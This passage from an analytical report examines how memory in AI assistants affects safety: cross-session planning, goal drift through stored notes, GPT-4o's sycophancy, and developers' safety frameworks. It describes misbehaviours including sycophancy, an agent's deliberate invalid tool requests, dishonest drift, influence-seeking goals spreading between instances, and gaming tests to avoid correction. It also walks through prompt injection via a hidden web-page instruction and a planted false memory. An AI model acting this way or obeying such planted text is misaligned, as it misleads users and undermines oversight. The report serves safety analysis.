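The interview's host, Robert Wiblin, shortened the limit to "over a week at most" in the summary he published with it, and described the limit as current practice. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that long-running models may act by themselves for days or even weeks. This raised the question of whether OpenAI was already training over longer periods than Shah had assumed, and whether that would change his prediction.

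OpenAI's post doesn't settle the question, because the length of a run doesn't show how long the training episodes were. A model trained on tasks of a few hours might keep working for weeks with the help of compaction. Shah recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, more than seven months before the post, and his own upper limit was a month. A two-week training episode would exceed the limit in the summary but not his.

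Shah's argument is about world takeover, and it does not rule out planning across ordinary chats. Many people return to an assistant within days. If a week-long training episode included all of one user's chats, training could reward Monday's reply for Thursday's result. Shah predicts that a model will try to get the highest score it can within the week, which in this case would mean planning across sessions. The episode could instead be one continuous job, which would teach the model nothing about separate chats.

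### How stored conclusions might change a system's goals

A system's aims could also change through what it remembers, even if training never rewards it for planning. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that new beliefs can change how a system applies its values. Some children become vegetarian when they learn how meat is made, though their concern for animals may not have changed. An agent might similarly conclude that some AI systems are people and save that conclusion. Its instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest to people would then cover those systems too.

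Arguably, only the agent's belief changes in this example, while its values stay the same, which is why Herd speaks of "functional" alignment. Anyone relying on the agent would notice the difference either way, but the remedy depends on which has changed. An owner can correct a false belief by editing one note. If many notes together have changed what the agent treats as important, there may be no single note to fix.

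Herd's early evidence is weak. He mentions reports of chatbots that call themselves Nova, claim to be self-aware and say they want to survive. Some people suspected that ChatGPT's memory made this more likely. Herd says he hadn't studied the reports closely or tried to reproduce them. He also notes that language models talking to each other at length have produced similarly radical statements, which suggests that a long conversation can lead to such statements without memory between sessions.

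*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), the third post in a series on agents that learn after release, describes three ways in which an agent's goals might change, one of which is through the work itself. A developer can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behaviour, but once an agent learns on the job, its employer's incentives determine what it is rewarded for. People paid by the hour may become less honest about their time, and the post predicts that some agents will drift in comparable ways. It cites an experiment in which an agent was trained to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Composer's deliberate use of invalid tool requests, described earlier, is a mild example from a real product.

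Goals might also change through reflection. The post uses Richard Ngo's term *value systematization* for when an agent comes to see its various values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, some people begin with ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that only total welfare matters. An agent with memory can save such a conclusion and build on it in later sessions.

It is less clear why an agent would question its goals at all, since it could think hard about how to organise a company's files without asking whether the job was worth doing. The post argues that planning already requires an agent to question its smaller goals, and that the agent may go on to question larger ones when its instructions conflict or don't cover a new situation. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent's conclusions would be harmful. The post treats some reflection of this kind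 as desirable, and Herd thinks it could make an agent's values either better or worse.

The third way is for one instance of a model to influence others through shared notes. The post draws on Alex Mallen's argument that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an instance a motive to pass them on. An instance whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet has no such motive. Chatbots have already spread "personas" indirectly by persuading users to post prompts that recreate those personas elsewhere. If an influence-seeking goal entered a shared store, the instances that adopted it would have reason to plan across sessions, even if training had assigned credit to each session separately.

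How serious these risks are depends partly on where the learning is stored. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes them as much worse when a system can change without limit and in ways people can't read, as it might through continual weight updates. Written notes are easier to inspect and correct, and ChatGPT's personalisation appears to be stored as such text. Readers of Herd's post wondered whether OpenAI was training a separate model for each user, but one who had raised the idea later agreed that tests suggested that ChatGPT used search and a written summary.

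Written notes are easy to copy, so an agent trying to reproduce what it had learned could copy a few files instead of stealing the model's weights. Being readable doesn't make the notes safe, since a monitor searching for hostile goals would probably have approved those in *The Memory Trap*.

The post also describes benefits of memory. A monitor can compare an agent's notes with its actions, and an agent that remembers what it did last week may be better able to explain why. Continual learning may also let a developer correct an agent sooner after a mistake. The post expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's values harder to override, and suggests that developers could repeat some of this training while the agent is in use.

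It is hard to test for slow changes in goals because a tester would have to recreate months of experience in which each memory influenced the next. Herd proposes starting with simple agents with memory in text-based worlds, where researchers can watch what the agents come to believe. *The Memory Trap* tested something similar on a small scale, but its notes came from at most fifteen practice repairs, and it measured whether agents misapplied a lesson, not whether their goals had changed.

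## The safety reasoning developers gave

When developers launched memory, they published some safety reasoning, usually a paragraph or two in a product announcement. The announcements deal with four concerns: privacy, the user's control over what the assistant remembers, memory's effects on the user, and hostile instructions planted in memory. A fifth concern is that the system itself could change over time, such as by learning to plan across sessions or slowly coming to behave differently. Developers discussed this mainly in documents about long runs and dangerous abilities.

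### Privacy and control

OpenAI announced its first test of ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, in a post with one paragraph on privacy and safety. The paragraph raised the questions of what ChatGPT should remember and how it should use that information. OpenAI said it was taking steps to "assess and mitigate biases" and was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as a user's health, unless the user asked it to.

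Google and Anthropic later set similar limits. According to Venkatachary, Gemini is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about a user's health, but it will discuss the subject if the user asks. Anthropic's assistant does not save notes on sensitive subjects by default.

Sensitive information can be hard to recognise. A user who keeps asking for recipes without sugar may never mention diabetes, yet a note about her diet could reveal it. Dash and colleagues found health details in ChatGPT's memories, which shows that OpenAI's steering had only partly worked.

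OpenAI also planned to give each GPT, a custom version of ChatGPT that anyone can build, a separate memory that its builder could not read. Users might then have to repeat information to each GPT. OpenAI has been more cautious with ChatGPT for Healthcare and regulated workspaces, where it leaves the rebuilt memory off by default but lets administrators make it available.

All of these companies' memory announcements describe ways to see, change or switch off memory. These controls work well for notes that are plainly wrong or private, but help less with notes that look harmless, like some of those in *The Memory Trap*.

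Privacy can also conflict with other kinds of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company stores incognito chats partly "for safety purposes" (*Anthropic adds memory to Claude Team and Enterprise, incognito for all*). If Anthropic deleted them immediately, it would have no record to examine if it later suspected abuse.

### Effects on the user

OpenAI didn't explain in 2024 which biases it had in mind, but a test in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows one possibility. A simulated user gives a name more common among men or women, then asks for something like a fairy tale. Graders check whether the replies contain harmful stereotypes that differ with the name. In this test the user gives the name in the same conversation, but memory could supply it months later, when the user has forgotten giving it.

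OpenAI first linked memory to sycophancy after a failed update in April 2025. It finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

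OpenAI wrote that memory contributes to "exacerbating the effects of sycophancy" in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Willison (2025), who had been suspicious of the memory feature, took this to mean that memory may have contributed but was not definitely the cause. The later experiments described above support OpenAI's first statement and partly support its second, since the effect varied widely between models.

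The lack of evidence in May 2025 means little, however, because OpenAI had not looked systematically. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who had tried it liked it. Afterwards the company promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat sycophancy as a reason to stop a launch.

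In its first explanation of the incident, quoted on its developer forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One way to correct this would be to reward a reply for how satisfied the user is weeks later. That might reduce flattery, but it would also lengthen the training episode and could give the model a reason to plan for the user's return. OpenAI's longer post listed remedies that do not require a longer training episode, namely better tests, more weight for expert judgement and an optional trial phase for users.

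Anthropic released memory to organisations first, in September 2025. It wrote that memory introduced "new safety considerations", that it had designed the feature for work and to avoid sensitive conversations, and that it would keep testing before offering memory more widely. Individual subscribers got memory six weeks later, after Anthropic had tested how Claude used it in conversations about wellbeing and in unusual cases.

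Anthropic raised three concerns about Claude's memory. The first was whether it could reinforce harmful patterns. For example, if a user repeatedly asks for ways to eat less, Claude might treat this as a standing goal and offer tips unasked. The second was over-accommodation, in which Claude gives too much weight to what a user seems to want. The third was whether memory could help users get around Claude's safeguards. For instance, someone might claim to be a pharmacist in one chat, then rely on the stored note when asking about lethal doses in another. These examples are hypothetical because Anthropic published none.

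Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* summarised the subject of Anthropic's tests as sycophancy and harmful conversations. Anthropic found areas where Claude's responses "needed refinement" and adjusted how memory worked. Finding these faults suggests that the tests were demanding enough to be useful, but Anthropic did not describe what it changed or release failure rates from before or after the changes. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* reported that the tests were meant to confirm that memory wouldn't cause these problems. Anthropic says only that it tested whether memory could cause them and then made improvements, which leaves open how often they still occur.

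The effects on users that Google described were mainly the kinds of mistake already covered. Some could be hurtful. For example, Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may not know about a death in the family. Personalised pictures and visual summaries could also be inaccurate, and Google was still trying these with selected testers before releasing them more broadly.

OpenAI's June 2026 post on its rebuilt memory covers harm in less depth than its first post on memory did. None of the three aims OpenAI tests is a safety aim, although one of them, following preferences, can overlap with safety. One of OpenAI's example preferences is an instruction not to mention a certain person again, and ignoring it could upset the user. The post reports no tests for sycophancy, sensitive information or planted instructions, though OpenAI may have run some, given its promise a year earlier.

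### Why ChatGPT agent started without memory

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it disabled memory, saying this would reduce the risk of a prompt injection stealing data from memory. It added that it might revisit the decision. The AI Agent Index entry *ChatGPT Agent* also lists memory as disabled at launch, but it cites OpenAI's system card, so it isn't independent confirmation.

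An attacker could steal a user's information by hiding text in a hotel's web page. When the user asks her agent to compare hotels, it reads the page, including a hidden instruction to type all the information it has about her into a booking form. An agent without memory has only the information in the current task and any accounts it can open, but one with memory might also have her home address, her children's names and her income.

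This was a serious worry because the agent resisted only some of the attacks in OpenAI's tests. In one set of attacks based on earlier expert testing, which targeted data already in the agent's context window, it resisted 78%. In another, which told it to fetch sensitive data first, it resisted 67%. Notes that software loads at the start of a session would be exposed to the first kind of attack, and notes that the agent can search for would be exposed to the second. An older OpenAI agent, the o3 version of Operator, had done slightly better on both sets.

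These figures overstate the danger to an ordinary user, because testers chose the attacks for their difficulty and OpenAI measured only the model, without the product's filters, monitors and confirmation requests. In sensitive places such as an email or bank account, the agent also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. Still, OpenAI had seen the agent fail a third of such tests, so it had good reason to limit the data an attacker could steal through it.

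Disabling memory would also have stopped a hostile page from leaving instructions for a later session, but the system card mentions only theft. The risk of planted instructions was already known. *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how a web page could make ChatGPT save a false memory that stopped it from answering in every later chat until the user found and removed the entry. According to the post, OpenAI regarded planted memories as a "model safety issue" rather than a security issue.

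The agent still had some persistence. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that users could schedule a finished task to repeat weekly, and that website cookies could remain between visits unless users deleted them. The agent could also read connected accounts such as Gmail, which might hold more private information than ChatGPT's notes. OpenAI advised users to disconnect any account a task didn't need. The launch post doesn't mention that memory was off.

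OpenAI's staff expected the restriction to be temporary. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of the agent team said that memory for agents would be "very important" and that agents should in future do things without being asked. By 2026 ChatGPT's scheduled tasks could draw on past chats.

### What the safety frameworks cover

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. A reader would most expect to find the fifth concern there. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, five days after ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats. The body of the document doesn't mention memory between chats, but four of its rules could apply to such memory.

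Under its safety framework, OpenAI reviews a change to an existing model if "significant new features" mean that its earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Memory could count as such a feature, but the framework covers only changes that could plausibly take a system past one of its danger thresholds in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far more than could result from an assistant remembering details for a birthday card.

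OpenAI also lists *long-range autonomy* as a research subject. This is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, well enough to enable a serious threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI placed it in a lower tier than hacking because the threat was not yet well enough understood. If a model reaches a High or Critical level of danger in one of the three main areas, the listed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. The definition concerns how long a model can keep acting towards a goal, and would apply whether the model did so in one run or in many linked by notes.

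The third passage lists arguments a developer might use to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm. One is that the model lacks "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". A model that loses everything when a chat closes would fit that description fairly well. If OpenAI had relied on this argument for a product, giving that product memory would have weakened the argument. The framework gives it only as an example, and doesn't mention the end of a chat.

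OpenAI addresses learning after release only indirectly. It treats the result of any single test as a lower limit on a model's abilities, since better surrounding software may bring out more, and it promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. It also requires a full review of small model updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. That rule would catch a model that suddenly became good at hacking, but it would be less likely to catch one like the imaginary CodeBot, which gradually refuses fewer requests while its abilities stay the same, unless someone noticed that its safeguards were failing.

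Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closer to addressing planning. It describes an exploratory approach to misalignment based on detecting when a model has enough *instrumental reasoning* to undermine human control. Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal, such as behaving well during a test to avoid correction. To plan deliberately across sessions, a system would need this ability, a reason to plan, and notes to plan with. The last two would depend on its training and the product around it.

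Google DeepMind attached no explicit limits on acceptable risk to these levels, which it called illustrative. It assesses risk when it first releases a new frontier model and continues parts of the process after release. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 17 April 2026. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the update merged misalignment with the risks of AI doing machine-learning research. The review calls the update an improvement but argues that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

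Anthropic describes its approach in *Voluntary commitments*. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, updated in February 2026, requires stronger safeguards once a model's abilities cross certain thresholds. A separate framework from December 2025 covers sabotage and loss of control by AI systems, as well as harmful manipulation. If an assistant used its notes to keep a user dependent on it, that could count as manipulation under this framework if the harm were large enough.

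OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk areas, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. This broadened OpenAI's coverage, since the 2025 Preparedness Framework had left persuasion to other company policies. OpenAI has since decided to replace the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising it after concluding that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described growing evidence that leading models can plan attacks in pursuit of broader goals. Both reports link the revision to hacking rather than memory.

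In date order, the statements fall under these concerns:

| Date | Document | Concerns | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI, first memory test | Privacy, control, effects on the user | Steering ChatGPT away from sensitive details |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Horizon | Research on long-range autonomy |
| May 2025 | OpenAI, sycophancy post | Effects on the user | Sycophancy tests before release |
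| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Privacy, control, hostile instructions | Memory disabled |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, memory for organisations | Privacy, control | Phased launch, separate projects |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, framework 3.0 | Horizon | Tests for instrumental reasoning |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, memory for subscribers | Control, effects on the user, bypassing safeguards | Tests and adjustments |
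| January 2026 | Venkatachary, Personal Intelligence | Privacy, control, effects on the user, hostile instructions | Connected apps off by default |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, rebuilt memory | Control | Memory summary page |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, long-running models | Horizon within a run | Monitoring the whole run |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, memory shared with Cowork | Privacy, control | Sensitive subjects off by default |

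The three entries about the system's horizon come from documents on frontier risk and long runs. The teams announcing memory features may have known that work well, but they didn't publicly apply it to memory.

### Was the fifth concern missed?

The criticism that developers overlooked this rests on the arguments of Herd and of Ding and colleagues, covered earlier. Someone who accepts those arguments would want a developer to test an assistant with months of accumulated notes before releasing memory, and to disclose whether training rewards behaviour in one chat for its results in another chat.

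None of the five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google memory documents in the table describes such a test or gives that information. Anthropic's test for harmful patterns comes closest, because a pattern can develop over several chats, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the test covered more than one chat. The reward OpenAI describes in its June 2026 post applies to a single answer.

Willison opened new chats to get rid of failed attempts, and he feared that ChatGPT's memory would bring them back. He was less worried once he learned that its memory of recent conversations left out the model's own replies. Leaving them out makes it harder for one chat's mistakes to spread and limits how much text the model can pass to itself. But it can also lose the assistant's corrections, as in the tests by Bensal and colleagues.

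Developers can reply that they never declared the session boundary a safeguard, and the documents mostly support this. OpenAI's passage about mechanisms to persist describes an argument that a developer could make, and no memory announcement presents the end of a chat as protection against misaligned behaviour. The "safety guardrail" between Claude's projects was meant instead to keep confidential conversations separate.

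The boundary between sessions can matter for safety even if no one called it a safeguard. For example, tests that start with an empty context window depend on that boundary, whatever its original purpose.

Developers can also answer that memory doesn't change the model's weights during use. If a note makes an assistant behave badly, deleting the note should usually restore the earlier behaviour, and one user's note can't alter the model for everyone else. Fixed weights also rule out the kind of gradual erosion in the CodeBot example.

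However, stored text can affect later versions of a model if the developer trains on it, as OpenAI and Google reserve the right to do. And *The Memory Trap* showed that notes can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

Another defence is that the other four concerns were more urgent. Users had seen ChatGPT store their health details, security researchers had planted false memories, and OpenAI had withdrawn a model because it flattered users, but nobody has shown an assistant planning across its users' chats. Some critics think developers already pay too much attention to distant dangers. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, complains that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused on possible catastrophes at the expense of harm from current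 systems, including ordinary chatbot errors. By her standard, a developer that addressed privacy and user wellbeing in its memory announcement had the right priorities.

A public announcement is an incomplete record of a company's reasoning. Anthropic mentioned its wellbeing tests in three sentences, and it could have examined longer-term effects without saying so.

These replies are strongest for February 2024, when ChatGPT's memory was a short list of notes and the assistant could do little except answer questions. They are weaker for August 2026, when Anthropic gave Cowork access to the notes from casual chats. Cowork can act on those notes, and Anthropic's announcement describes no new safety tests. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that its usual tests had missed failures in long runs.
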